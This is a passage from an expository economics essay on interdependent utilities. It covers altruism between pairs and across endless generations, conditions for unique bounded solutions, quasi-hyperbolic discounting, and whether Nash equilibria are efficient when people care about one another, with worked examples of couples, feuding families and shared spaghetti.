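Heifetz and colleagues report that Hori also proves a version without the constants. If the functions are bounded, the slopes need only pass the Hawkins–Simon test at each point separately. The bound prevents utilities from growing without limit, as they did in the example with e⁻ᵛ.

Hori then turns the question around. Given some utility functions over allocations, could they come from people who care about one another's utilities? He proves that they could if and only if they meet three conditions at every allocation:

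- People respect one another's tastes. If Ben would swap two apples for a pear, Anna must value apples and pears in his basket at the same rate. The mother who wants her son to eat vegetables fails this.
- For each good, the table showing how everyone's utility responds to everyone's consumption passes the Hawkins–Simon test. For two people, this means that the product of the effects on their own utilities exceeds the product of the effects on each other's.
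- Concern for someone is at least as strong as the concern that reaches them through others. Suppose Clara's consumption raises her own utility by one unit and Ben's by 0.5, and that a unit of utility from Ben's own consumption brings Anna 0.5. Then Clara's unit must bring Anna at least 0.25.

The last condition resembles transitivity in altruism networks, but here the strength of care can change from one allocation to the next. Hori doesn't require utilities to be weighted sums of private payoffs, or even require each person to have a separate private payoff that the others can value.

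When the square-root couple's payoffs are between −0.25 and 0, Hori's ban on effects of the wrong sign rules out the lower solution and leaves the upper one. The ban doesn't single out one solution for the capped couple, because their highest and lowest solutions both respond in the right direction.

### Why boundedness and uniqueness are separate requirements

Ray and Vohra require that a round of updating shrink very large utilities and that there be exactly one solution. Neither requirement implies the other. The square-root couple meets the first requirement but has two solutions when both payoffs are zero. The couple with constant weights of 2 has exactly one solution but fails the first requirement.

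The function φ shows why one might want both. If φ is continuous and bounded, φ(u) is above u when u is very low and below u when u is very high. If there is only one solution, φ(u) must cross u from above to below there, and the effects have the right sign. With two constant weights of 2, φ(u) crosses u only once, but in the wrong direction. With capped weights of 2, it crosses three times, and the middle crossing is in the wrong direction. Any bounded continuous pair with a wrong-way crossing must have at least two other solutions, one on each side of it. So a cap can't correct excessive love without creating more solutions. Ray and Vohra remark that something similar happens with two people whose weights are −2, because their solution is no longer unique once their hatred is bounded.

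For larger groups, Ray and Vohra apply both requirements to every subgroup, holding everyone else's utilities fixed, and also assume continuity. Under these assumptions, they prove that an action that would raise someone's utility if everyone else's stayed the same also raises it once all the utilities have adjusted. They use this result to prove that people's independent choices are efficient.

### Whether several solutions are a defect

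An economist who wants to rank allocations has good reason to avoid multiple solutions. If the same dinner could leave Anna and Ben at 40 and 34 or at −20 and −26, the equations don't determine whether it is better than another dinner. Pearce, Bergstrom and Hori looked for conditions that give each allocation one list of utilities, and Ray and Vohra assume this uniqueness from the start. But Ray and Vohra don't think every interdependent system should satisfy it. They find it defensible when people really do affect one another only through their utilities, and "not always" even then.

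Vasquez and Weretka allow several solutions in games where each player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on the utilities the others actually reach. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and that, apart from coincidental cases, the number of equilibria is finite. These results rule out little of what emotional contagion might produce. Because there can be several solutions, the players' actions may not determine how happy anyone is.

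The couple's past would determine which solution they are at. Suppose the capped couple have equal private payoffs of 10, and both are at the highest solution, a utility of 40. If their payoffs fall steadily to −14, their utilities fall to 16. At −16 the highest solution no longer exists, and their utilities drop to −46. If their payoffs then recover to 14, their utilities rise only to −16, although a couple who had never been through the bad period would be at 44. They stay at the lower solution until their payoffs rise above 15.

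This seems to describe some families, who stay unhappy long after the original trouble has passed. It also weakens the complaint about ranking, because small changes in circumstances leave the couple near their current solution. They can therefore compare two similar dinners without knowing the other solutions. Only a change large enough to move them to another solution requires a separate account of which one they will reach.

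Evidence of emotional contagion doesn't by itself show that real couples work this way, because Anna and Ben also catch each other's moods when their weights are a constant 0.5, and then they have only one solution. For there to be several stable solutions, the product of their slopes must exceed 1 somewhere in the range of feeling. Evidence for that would be couples who stay at different levels of happiness despite having the same circumstances and the same feelings for each other, or couples whose recovery lags behind their fortunes, as in the example.

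## An endless line of parents and children

Every group so far has had a finite number of members, but a family line need not end. A mother who cares about her son's utility also cares indirectly about his children's utility, and through them about the utility of people born centuries from now. If nobody expects the line to end, the interdependent system has infinitely many equations, and some results for finite groups no longer hold.

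### Care that runs only forward

Number the generations 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treat each one as a single person with a private payoff of fₜ. If each generation puts a weight of b on the next one's utility, the system is

Uₜ = fₜ + bUₜ₊₁

Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, used care of this kind to argue that public debt need not make people feel richer, since parents would leave larger bequests to help their children pay the taxes. Millner (2016), in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, solves the system by repeated substitution. Replacing U₁ with its own formula, then U₂, and so on for n generations gives

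U₀ = f₀ + bf₁ + b²f₂ + … + bⁿ⁻¹fₙ₋₁ + bⁿUₙ

If the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, U₀ is a discounted sum of private payoffs, in which the payoff of the generation s steps ahead has weight bˢ. If b is 0.5, a parent gives the child's payoff a weight of 0.5 and the grandchild's 0.25, as Anna does with Ben and Clara. Economists commonly discount the future this way, and Millner calls the recursion perhaps the simplest justification for doing so.

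The size of b depends on how many children each parent has. Groth (2016), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, writes it as (1 + n)/(1 + R), where 1 + n is the number of children per parent and R measures how strongly parents favor their own generation. So b is below 1 only if R is greater than n. A parent who puts a weight of 0.3 on each child has a b of 0.6 with two children and 1.2 with four.

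### Happiness that comes from nobody's payoff

Suppose b is 0.5 and every private payoff is 1. The discounted sum then gives everyone a utility of 2, but other lists of utilities satisfy the equations just as well:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rising without limit | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Falling without limit | 1 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −14 |

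In the rising list, generation 0 has utility 3 because its child has utility 4, the child has 4 because the grandchild has 6, and so on. Each generation's extra utility comes from the next generation, never from anyone's private payoff. For any number K, we can add Kb⁻ᵗ to the utility of every generation t and still have a solution, because b times the amount added for the child equals the amount added for the parent.

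A finite network without loops always has exactly one solution. This line has no loops either, but it has no last person to work back from.

The usual remedy is to require utilities to be bounded, with the same ceiling and floor for every generation. When b is below 1, the added amounts grow without limit unless K is zero, so the discounted sum is the only bounded solution. Ending the family after n generations and then letting n grow gives the same solution. U₀ is 1 with one generation, 1.5 with two and 1.75 with three, and it approaches 2 as n grows.

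Requiring utilities to be bounded is sometimes too strict. If private payoffs grow by 20% per generation, the discounted sum is 2.5 times the current payoff, which is finite for each generation but has no upper bound across generations. In such cases it is enough to require that utilities grow more slowly than the added amounts, which double every generation. Shinotsuka assumes bounded utilities for simplicity and notes that relaxing this assumption requires a more elaborate choice of function spaces.

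*Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser 2008) instead justifies setting K to zero on the grounds that the added term contains none of the private payoffs. This seems right if K is the same whatever happens, because it then doesn't change anyone's ranking of outcomes. But the equations allow K to vary with the outcome. It could be 1 if generation 0 plants apples and 0 if it plants pears, and every generation would then prefer apples for a reason unrelated to private payoffs. Requiring utilities to be bounded rules out such a K.

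Requiring utilities to be bounded no longer picks out a single solution once b reaches 1. If b is 1 and every payoff is 1, each generation's utility must be one unit lower than its parent's, so no bounded solution exists. If b is 2 and every payoff is still 1, there are infinitely many bounded solutions, because we can give generation 0 any utility and calculate the rest from Uₜ₊₁ = (Uₜ − fₜ)/2. Starting at 3, for example, gives 1, 0, −0.5 and so on, and the utilities approach −1 from any starting point.

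### Care for parents as well as children

Now let each generation also put a weight of a on its parent's utility:

Uₜ = fₜ + aUₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₊₁

Suppose for now that the line has no beginning either. To find the reduced form, give one person a private payoff of 1 and everyone else nothing. Her ancestors and descendants are then happy only through care. The equations are the same all along the line, so we can look for a solution in which each ancestor has p times the utility of their own child. An ancestor whose child has a utility of 1 is then at p, and that ancestor's parent is at p², so the equation becomes

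p = ap² + b

This has two roots. The larger one exceeds 1 when a + b is below 1, and would make ancestors happier the longer ago they lived, without limit. The bounded solution uses the smaller root. With s standing for √(1 − 4ab), it is

p = (1 − s)/(2a)

On the other side, each descendant has q times the utility of their own parent. The same argument gives q = a + bq², and so

q = (1 − s)/(2b)

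A child's payoff affects a parent's utility p times as much as it affects the child's own utility. Since everyone responds equally to their own payoff, p is also a parent's reduced-form weight on a child. Weights are multiplied by p for each generation forward and by q for each generation back. One unit of private payoff raises a person's own utility by 1/s.

With a at 0.2 and b at 0.4, s is about 0.825, p is about 0.44 and q is about 0.22.

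| | Grandparent | Parent | Self | Child | Grandchild | Great-grandchild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruistic weight | 0 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced-form weight | 0.048 | 0.219 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.192 | 0.084 |

The weight on a child is 0.438 instead of 0.4 because of the round trips between the child and later generations. If nobody cared about their parents, the weights on the next three generations would be 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. So when people care about their parents, their grandparents care more about the future.

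If the line has a first generation, the weights on descendants stay the same, because the chains that determine them never pass through anyone's ancestors. The weights on parents start at 0.2 for the founders' children and rise to 0.217 and 0.219 over the next two generations, almost reaching their final value.

Giving weight to a grandparent's utility needs some explanation if the grandparent is dead. Fels and Zeckhauser argue that people who inherit a clean planet, a proud religious tradition or the family silver have reason to give weight to what their ancestors hoped for. They acknowledge that past generations may not see what happens, but their model assumes that those generations' expectations of later ones are correct. A grandmother's utility can then depend on her great-grandson's through her accurate forecast of it, so the future doesn't have to affect the past.

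### The limit on two-sided care

If a + b is below 1, there is exactly one bounded solution, because each update multiplies the largest error in any bounded list of utilities by at most a + b. If a + b is exactly 1 and every private payoff is 1, no bounded solution exists when the line has no beginning. If a + b is above 1, the solution becomes perverse or is no longer unique, or utilities grow without limit.

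A finite family can have a sensible solution with larger weights than an endless one. With n generations, the spectral radius is 2√(ab) × cos(π/(n + 1)), which is always below 2√(ab). When both weights are 0.6, it is 0.97 for four generations and 1.04 for five, so the family has a sensible solution with four generations but not with five.

If 4ab is below 1, every finite line passes the Hawkins–Simon test, however long it is, but the infinite line may still not be well behaved. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 1.2, so 4ab is 0.48. In a very long line, a parent's reduced-form weight is about 1.39 on a child, 1.94 on a grandchild and 2.71 on a great-grandchild. Each weight is finite, but their sum grows without limit as the family gets longer. If everyone has a private payoff of 1, generation 0's utility also grows without limit.

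In *Making sense of two-sided altruism*, Kimball (1987) studied two-sided care with the same weights in every generation and called the problem of endless reflection a "Hall of Mirrors". Hori and Kanaya (1989) used a Hawkins–Simon type condition. Bergstrom revisited both theories with his dominant-diagonal condition for infinite matrices. As Shinotsuka states it, this condition allows the weights to vary across generations, but requires a bounded list of positive numbers, one for each generation. If each of the other generations' numbers is multiplied by the weight a generation places on it, that generation's own number must exceed the sum of these products by at least some fixed amount.

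These numbers act as a change of units. In a finite group they can be any positive numbers, but here they must not grow without limit or shrink towards zero. Otherwise we could rescale weights of 0.1 and 1.2 so that each generation's weights summed to 0.69, and a line whose utilities have no bound would pass the test. With constant weights a and b, equal numbers satisfy Bergstrom's condition exactly when a + b is below 1, and when they fail, so does every other allowed list.

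When the weights vary, his condition allows some generations to care much more than others. Suppose warm and cool generations alternate. Warm ones put a weight of 0.8 on each of their parent and child, a total of 1.6, and cool ones put 0.2 on each, a total of 0.4. If we assign the number 2 to the warm generations and 1 to the cool ones, the condition holds, because 2 exceeds 1.6 × 1 by 0.4 and 1 exceeds 0.4 × 2 by 0.2.

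Shinotsuka reaches a similar result by dividing the line into blocks of equal length. Each block must pass the Hawkins–Simon test by itself, and care between blocks must be small by a suitable measure. The alternating line passes when divided into blocks of two. Shinotsuka treats the infinite matrix as an operation that turns one bounded list of utilities into another, rather than as a limit of finite matrices, as Bergstrom does. This excludes unbounded solutions from the start.

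### Two routes when care is not linear

Shinotsuka also lets each generation have its own function, which may depend on the utilities of all earlier and later generations. His two theorems, which use Tarski's theorem and contractions, place different conditions on an infinite line of generations.

The Tarski route still needs a limit on how much others can affect each generation, but the limits can differ between generations and need no common ceiling. There may again be several solutions, and sometimes a great many. Suppose each parent's utility is a private payoff of 1 plus twice the child's utility, with the second part kept between −10 and 10. Then everyone can have a utility of 11, or everyone can have −9. The list 3, 1, 0, −0.5 and so on from the linear case is also a solution, as is a similar list from any starting point between −9 and 11.

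The contraction argument gives exactly one bounded solution. It requires continuity and a common bound on every generation's utility when everyone else's utility is at a given level. The decisive requirement is a uniform limit on how much each generation cares about all the others combined. There must be a single δ below 1 such that, if everyone else's utility changes by at most one unit, no generation's utility changes by more than δ.

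Having every generation's total weight below 1 is not enough. Suppose care runs only forward and the weights are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, 24/25 and so on, approaching 1. Successive generations can then have happiness that comes from nobody's payoff, with values 1, 1.33, 1.5, 1.6, 1.67 and so on, never exceeding 2. Requiring bounded utilities doesn't rule this out, because the product of all the weights is one half instead of zero. And if every private payoff is 1, the discounted sum is infinite.

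Infinite lines also allow a kind of care that a table of weights can't show. For example, each generation's utility could be its private payoff plus twice the level that utilities approach in the long run. No single generation affects that level, so every altruistic weight is zero and the table passes every test. Yet if all payoffs are 1, a constant utility must satisfy U = 1 + 2U, so U = −1. Shinotsuka explicitly excludes such care when he derives the uniform limit from a table of weights.

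### Care for all later generations at once

A grandmother usually cares about her granddaughter directly, and not only because her son does. Fels and Zeckhauser give each generation a weight on every later one, which fades by a constant factor r per generation:

Uₜ = fₜ + c(rUₜ₊₁ + r²Uₜ₊₂ + r³Uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here c sets the overall strength of care and r lies between 0 and 1. (They also include a term for the generation's own utility, which only rescales the weights.) The weights add up to cr/(1 − r), which is below 1 exactly when

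r(1 + c) < 1

This is their condition for reduced-form weights that decline with distance. It keeps the sum of the weights finite, so the system has one bounded solution.

We can find the reduced form by adding up chains of care. A chain from generation 0 to generation s either stops at each generation in between or skips it. Its length in generations always contributes rˢ, and each stop multiplies the chain by a further c. There are s − 1 generations in between, so the total is

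crˢ(1 + c)ˢ⁻¹

With c and r both at 0.5, the altruistic weights on the next three generations are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the reduced-form weights are 0.25, 0.188 and 0.141. The reduced-form weights fall by three quarters from oneself to one's child, then by a quarter with each later generation. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting and usually write the weight on generation s as βδˢ. Here β is c/(1 + c), which equals one third, and δ is r(1 + c), which equals 0.75.

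Since c/(1 + c) is below 1, a generation that cares in this way always favors itself more than it would under steady discounting. In 1968, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used "perfect altruism" for the case without this extra drop, where people compare themselves with their children just as they compare any later generation with the one after it. Fels and Zeckhauser conclude that perfect altruism is incompatible with caring about total utilities. That conclusion depends on how widely people care. Barro's parents, who care about the total utilities of only their own children, have weights of 1, b, b² and so on, with no extra drop.

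Galperti and Strulovici (2017) connect the two cases in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*. If r shrinks towards zero while cr stays fixed, direct care for grandchildren and later generations disappears, β approaches 1, and discounting becomes steady again. They infer that quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak had called imperfect altruism, reflects the deeper concern for later generations.

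Not every pattern of discounting can come from care of this kind. As in altruism networks, a parent's weight on a grandchild can't be smaller than the weight the grandchild gets through the child. If all generations are alike, a parent whose reduced-form weight on the child is 0.5 must put at least 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) on the grandchild, so a weight of 0.2 is impossible. Millner credits Saez-Marti and Weibull (2005) with identifying when a pattern can come from positive weights on all later generations.

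Fels and Zeckhauser also consider generations that care equally about the past and the future. The same weights apply in both directions, so their total doubles and the limit tightens to r(1 + 2c) < 1. If r = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the reduced-form weights are 0.158 on a parent or child, 0.102 on a grandparent or grandchild, and 0.065 one generation further away. Between this limit and r = 1, the added solutions oscillate from generation to generation with constant amplitude instead of growing. The equations can't exclude them because they are bounded.

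### When care for descendants levels off

Galperti and Strulovici derive a more general form from axioms about how generation 0 ranks streams of consumption:

U₀ = f₀ + rG(U₁) + r²G(U₂) + r³G(U₃) + …

G is an increasing function that converts a later generation's utility into a benefit for generation 0. The axioms imply that G is bounded, so care alone can't make anyone infinitely happy or unhappy, although private payoffs can be unbounded. They also imply that the average slope of G between any two utilities is below (1 − r)/r. This limit is 1 when r is 0.5 and about 0.11 when r is 0.9. It falls as r rises because care then fades more slowly and reaches more people.

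A given G is guaranteed to have a solution under a slightly stronger condition, that its slope stay below some fixed number less than (1 − r)/r. Total care then has a uniform limit below 1. There is exactly one solution in which the effect of a change in consumption shrinks to zero as the change moves further into the future. Requiring this property rules out all other solutions, as boundedness did for Barro's parents.

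The reduced-form weights depend on how well off people are, as they did for the square-root couple. A chain can still either stop at or skip each generation in between, but a stop now multiplies the chain by the slope of G at that generation's utility instead of by a constant. Suppose r is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5 for both child and grandchild. Generation 0's weight is then 0.25 on the child and 0.188 on the grandchild, as before. If the child becomes so well off that the slope at the child's utility falls to 0.2, the weight on the child drops to 0.1 and the weight on the grandchild drops to 0.15. The grandchild's weight drops because the child's pleasure in the grandchild's good fortune now counts for less. The weights are independent of people's circumstances only if G is a straight line, and G can be both straight and bounded only if utilities are bounded.

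### Descendants with different feelings

In Galperti and Strulovici's model, generation 0 judges its descendants' utilities by its own preferences. Millner objects that this is paternalistic if later people care more or less about the future than generation 0 does. His model lets members of the same generation differ, but gives everyone alive at the same time the same private payoff.

Suppose half of each generation puts a weight of 0.8 on the next generation's average utility, and the other half puts 0.2. The average utility then follows Barro's recursion with a weight of 0.5. Someone with a weight of 0.8 counts the next three generations' private payoffs at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If she assumed that all her descendants shared her weight, she would count them at 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. Someone with a weight of 0.2 counts them at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, instead of 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. In both cases, the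 variation among descendants brings the weights on later generations closer to those of someone with the average weight.

Only the average weight has to be below 1 here. If half the people had a weight of 1.5 and half a weight of 0.1, the average would be 0.8, and even those with a weight of 1.5 would have finite utilities. Beyond the next generation, everybody discounts at the same rate. Millner proves that people still discount at the same rate in the long run when they care directly about many later generations and their weights fade differently. He also shows that such differences rule out exact quasi-hyperbolic discounting in Galperti and Strulovici's linear model, both for individuals and for society.

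## Choosing actions: efficiency, sharing and the prisoner's dilemma

In most of the examples so far, Anna and Ben had no control over their private payoffs. Now suppose that they do. Anna picks an action x, Ben picks an action y, and

U₁ = f(x) + aU₂

U₂ = g(y) + bU₁

Anna's private payoff depends only on what she does, and Ben's only on what he does. If she takes up the trumpet, the noise doesn't bother him. Her playing affects him only through how much better or worse off it makes her.

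A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each person, from which nobody can raise their own utility by changing only their own action. A list of actions is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other list would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Many games have inefficient equilibria. The best-known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. With Anna's utility first, one version is:

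| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Anna defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna gains 1 by defecting, and the same is true for him. So both defect and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Ray and Vohra's theorem

Ray and Vohra prove that every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal if people affect one another only through their utilities and the conditions from the section on varying care hold. The result covers any number of people, whether their feelings are positive, negative or mixed, even though love and hate make every action affect other people. The conditions must hold for every list of actions. The whole group and each subgroup must be coherent, meaning that there is exactly one solution and that updating shrinks very large utilities. Each person's utility must also respond to the others' without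 jumps.

With constant weights, Anna's utility is (f(x) + ag(y))/(1 − ab), so when ab is below 1 she does best by making f as large as possible, whatever Ben does. Likewise, he does best by making g as large as possible. Their feelings don't change their actions. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, similarly observes that in markets where nobody can influence anyone else's payoff, people who care about others behave exactly as selfish people would.

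If both weights are positive, Anna and Ben both want f and g to be as large as possible, so the equilibrium is efficient. It can also be efficient when the weights are negative, even though each of them would like the other to do badly. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, both weights are −0.5 and each person's private payoff is highest when their action is 0.5. At the equilibrium both have a utility of 1. If Anna chose 0 instead, her utility would fall to 0.5 and Ben's would rise to 1.25. No change would help both, because private payoffs can only fall from their highest values, and each person would gain overall only if the other's private loss were more than twice their own, which can't be true of both.

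The outcome in which Anna harms herself is also Pareto optimal, since any change from it would hurt one of them. But it isn't an equilibrium, so the converse of the theorem is false, as *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) also notes.

When everyone is benevolent, a single list of utilities is best for everybody. Ray and Vohra show this by taking any two outcomes and giving each person the action they took in the one they preferred. If the others' utilities are at the higher of their two levels, each person gets at least their own higher level, and further rounds of updating can only raise it. So this combination of actions is at least as good for everyone as either outcome. If the industrialising firms from the first section affect each other only through profits, they can't get stuck with nobody building a factory because nobody else does.

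Ray and Vohra connect their result to Amartya Sen, who showed in 1970 that letting people decide their own private affairs can lead to outcomes everyone dislikes if people care what others do. This conflict disappears when people care only about how well others fare and the theorem's conditions hold.

### The proof for two people

Suppose Anna and Ben are at an equilibrium where both have a utility of 10 and, contrary to the theorem, a different pair of actions would give both 12. Let A(v) be Anna's utility when she takes her new action and Ben's utility is v, and let B(u) be Ben's utility when he takes his new action and Anna's utility is u. Then A(12) = 12 and B(12) = 12, and by coherence no other pair of utilities solves u = A(v) and v = B(u).

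The proof uses φ, the function from the section on varying care that goes from one person's utility to the other's and back. In a coherent and continuous pair, φ gives a value higher than its input if the input is below the first person's solution, and lower if the input is above it.

A(10) can't be more than 10, because the old actions are an equilibrium. Suppose Anna alone switches. When her utility is 10, Ben's is still 10, so a trip that starts from her 10 ends at A(10). If A(10) were above 10, the trip would lead upwards, so her new solution would be above 10 and she would gain by switching. For the same reason, B(10) is at most 10.

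Now let both switch, and write p for A(10). A trip that starts from Ben's 10 ends at B(p), which must be above 10 because 10 is below his solution of 12. But B(10) is at most 10, so p can't equal 10 and must be lower. If Ben is benevolent, this is a contradiction, because he can't be better off with Anna at p than with Anna at 10.

If Ben isn't benevolent, the proof needs one more step. As Anna's utility rises from p to 10, Ben's response goes from above 10 to 10 or less. It doesn't jump, so it equals 10 at some q that is above p and no higher than 10. A trip that starts with Anna at q takes Ben to 10 and then takes Anna down to A(10), which is p. But q is below her solution of 12, so the trip should have led upwards. The better pair of actions therefore can't exist.

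Ray and Vohra use a diagram for the two-person case, where a counterexample would require two curves that should cross once to cross twice. The diagram doesn't extend to larger groups. For those, they show that any counterexample would contain one with fewer people, and so on down to one person. A person alone can't be a counterexample, because someone who has chosen their best action has no better outcome available.

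### What happens without each condition

Theodore Bergstrom supplied an example in which two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, each drink between 0 and 1 units of whiskey. Each one's private payoff is the amount he drinks, and each puts a weight of −2 on the other's utility. If Hatfield drinks x and McCoy drinks y, the only solution gives Hatfield

−x/3 + 2y/3

Drinking lowers the drinker's own utility, so in equilibrium neither drinks and both have a utility of 0. If both drank 1 unit, each would have a utility of 1/3. Every pair of actions has exactly one solution, but updating doubles large utilities, so the system isn't coherent. The proof fails at its first step because a unit of whiskey would raise Hatfield's utility by 1 if McCoy's stayed at 0, but leaves Hatfield worse off once both utilities adjust.

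The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Suppose cooperating brings a private payoff of 9 and defecting brings 6, and both weights are again −2. If both cooperate, each has a utility of 9 − 2 × 3 = 3. If both defect, each has 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. If only Anna defects, she has 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 and Ben has 9 − 2 × 4 = 1. These are the utilities in the earlier table.

So one can write the prisoner's dilemma as a system in which people affect each other only through utilities. Ray and Vohra prove that this is possible with continuous functions for a very wide range of games. The main requirement is that whenever a change in other people's actions matters to one person, it also matters to at least one of the others. Their efficiency theorem then implies that if the game has an inefficient equilibrium, every such system must violate one of the conditions. Here are three ways to write the prisoner's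 dilemma:

| Feelings | Continuous | Large utilities shrink | Solutions if both cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of −2 at every level | Yes | No | 3, 3 |
| The same, but with a floor at zero | Yes | Yes | 3, 3 or 9, 0 or 0, 9 |
| A floor at zero, and sudden relief | No | Yes | 3, 3 |

In the second version, nobody's utility can go below zero, and negative utilities count as zero in the other person's equation. That bounds the system but lets one enemy be happy while the other is miserable. The third version removes these lopsided solutions with a jump. When Ben's utility rises past 4.5, the utility of an Anna who cooperates leaps from 0 to 4.5, and if she defects it leaps from 0 to 3 when his passes 3. (Ray and Vohra give the jumps without a floor. Their formulas then grow without limit when the other person's utility is very negative, so they need something like the floor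 to be bounded, and adding it doesn't change any solution.)

Ray and Vohra conclude that continuity is more than a technical convenience here. It is hard to imagine someone who is miserable at an enemy's good fortune but stops being miserable when the enemy does slightly better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoff naturally depends on what the other player does, and players would need very strange feelings for it to depend instead on how well the other player fares.

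Subgroup coherence matters only with three or more people. Ray and Vohra construct a three-person example in which every list of actions has exactly one solution. One equilibrium gives utilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.26, even though another list of actions would give everybody 1. Subgroup coherence fails here because, if the first person's utility is held at 0.95 and the second person takes the better action, there are three solutions for the second and third people's utilities.

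### Efficiency without coherence

Heifetz and colleagues prove efficiency by assuming their P-matrix condition instead of coherence. They also use a simpler equilibrium, in which each person chooses their best action taking the others' utilities as given, and the utilities are consistent with one another. Anna doesn't have to work out how her choice will affect Ben's feelings and how those will in turn affect hers. If every list of actions has a solution, these equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria.

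The proof for constant weights uses David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido's result that multiplying a list of numbers, not all zero, by a P-matrix preserves the sign of at least one non-zero entry. The table B, which turns private payoffs into utilities, is a P-matrix whenever I − A is one. At an equilibrium, everyone's private payoff is as high as it can be, so a change of actions can lower some payoffs but can't raise any. If any payoff falls, at least one person whose payoff falls also loses utility, so no change can be a Pareto improvement.

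This adds pairs such as the one with weights of 2 and −1, which Ray and Vohra's conditions exclude. It also adds systems that have no solution for some lists of actions, because the proof doesn't need a solution for every list.

Ray and Vohra still cover some cases that Heifetz and colleagues don't, such as a choice between just two actions. Heifetz and colleagues need smooth functions and actions that vary continuously. The P-matrix condition also has to hold at utilities that nobody reaches. The square-root couple with private payoffs of 0.1 have one solution and are coherent if negative utilities count as zero, but their slopes are too steep near zero to pass the P-matrix test.

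With constant weights, people's feelings never change what they do, but they can if the strength of feeling depends on the action. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the utilities are

U₁ = x(1 − x) − 2xU₂

U₂ = y(1 − y) + yU₁/8

We can picture x and y as the shares of free time that Anna and Ben spend at a club where each hears news of the other. The more Anna goes, the more Ben's happiness bothers her, while he enjoys hearing about her. Both would choose 0.5 without these feelings, but because of them Anna cuts her time to 0.246 and Ben raises his slightly, to 0.504. Their utilities are then 0.061 and 0.254, compared with 0 and 0.25 if both had stayed at 0.5.

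### A fixed amount of spaghetti

Both theorems assume that any combination of actions is possible. This is false when people share a fixed supply, because Ben can eat more only if Anna eats less. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the Romeo and Juliet puzzle from Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*.

Suppose Anna and Ben each own one plate of spaghetti and some money. Each person's private payoff is the square root of the spaghetti they eat plus the money they keep. They can buy and sell but can't give anything away. Anna puts a weight of 2 on Ben's utility and he puts 1/4 on hers. The product is 1/2, so the system is well behaved. If Anna eats s plates and Ben eats t, and we leave out the constant amount that comes from money, the solution is

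U₁ = 2√s + 4√t

U₂ = 0.5√s + 2√t

In the market, each person chooses their own spaghetti and money, and does best by maximising their own private payoff. Since they have the same tastes, neither sells to the other. Each eats one plate, which gives Anna 6 and Ben 2.5.

Suppose a planner instead divides the two plates so as to maximise the sum of the utilities, leaving the money where it is. That sum is 2.5√s + 6√t. At the best division, an extra bit of spaghetti adds the same amount to the sum whoever eats it, so √s/√t must equal 2.5/6. Anna then gets about 0.30 of a plate and Ben gets 1.70. Her utility rises to 6.31 and his to 2.88, so both prefer this to the market outcome. (Heifetz and colleagues print slightly lower figures, 6.28 and 2.87.)

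The problem here is with the market, not with the circle of care. Anna would rather Ben had some of her spaghetti, but the market gives her no way to act on that. Ray and Vohra compare their theorem with the standard result that competitive markets are efficient when people care only about their own consumption. In such a market, my eating leaves less for you, but I pay for what I take. In Ray and Vohra's setting, nobody pays for effects on others, but when everyone has chosen their best action, a small change in one person's action has almost no effect on that person's utility, and so almost none on anyone else's. The two arguments can't be combined when people in a market also care about one another. Prices don't reflect Anna's wish to make Ben richer, and a planner can redistribute in a way the traders can't.

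In this economy, the market outcome is efficient if each weight, and not just their product, is below 1. In the section on pairs, the size of a single weight meant little because it depended on the units. Here it matters, because plates of spaghetti give the two utilities a common measure. Measuring Ben's utility in units three times smaller would change the weights to 2/3 and 3/4, but it would also make his private payoff from each plate three times Anna's, so she would have the same reason as before to want him to have more. Heifetz and colleagues leave open the general question of which economies with interdependent utilities have efficient markets.

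### Gifts and cake

Letting people give things away solves the problem for this couple. If Anna can give away spaghetti, she gives Ben 0.6 of a plate, which brings her to 6.32 and him to 2.85. After that, neither can gain unless the other loses.

Gifts may not lead to an efficient outcome when there are three people. Suppose Anna and Ben each have an income of 12 and put a weight of 0.5 on the utility of Clara, who has nothing. They don't care about each other, and everyone's private payoff is the logarithm of their consumption. In equilibrium, Anna and Ben each give 2.4, so the three consume 9.6, 9.6 and 4.8. If each gave 4, all three would consume 8. Anna's and Ben's utilities would rise from 3.05 to 3.12, and Clara would be much better off. But Anna doesn't care about Ben, so she ignores the fact that her gift to Clara also raises his utility. Heifetz and colleagues mention that Kenneth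 Arrow found inefficiency in a three-person gift game in 1981. They attribute the inefficiency to the rules of the game, which let one person's action directly change another's consumption.

They explain an older result about generations in a similar way. Pearce (2008), in *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans*, studied people who eat from the same cake one after another and care about one another's utilities. Even if each person chooses well and correctly predicts what later people will do, the result is not Pareto optimal.

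An example with three generations shows how this can happen. The cake has size 100, and private payoffs are again logarithms of consumption. Each parent puts a weight of 0.25 on the child's utility, and the first generation also puts 0.125 directly on the grandchild's. The first generation's reduced-form weights are then 0.25 on the child and 0.188 on the grandchild.

| | First | Second | Third |
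| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each generation decides for itself | 69.6 | 24.3 | 6.1 |
| A division that all three prefer | 68 | 24 | 8 |

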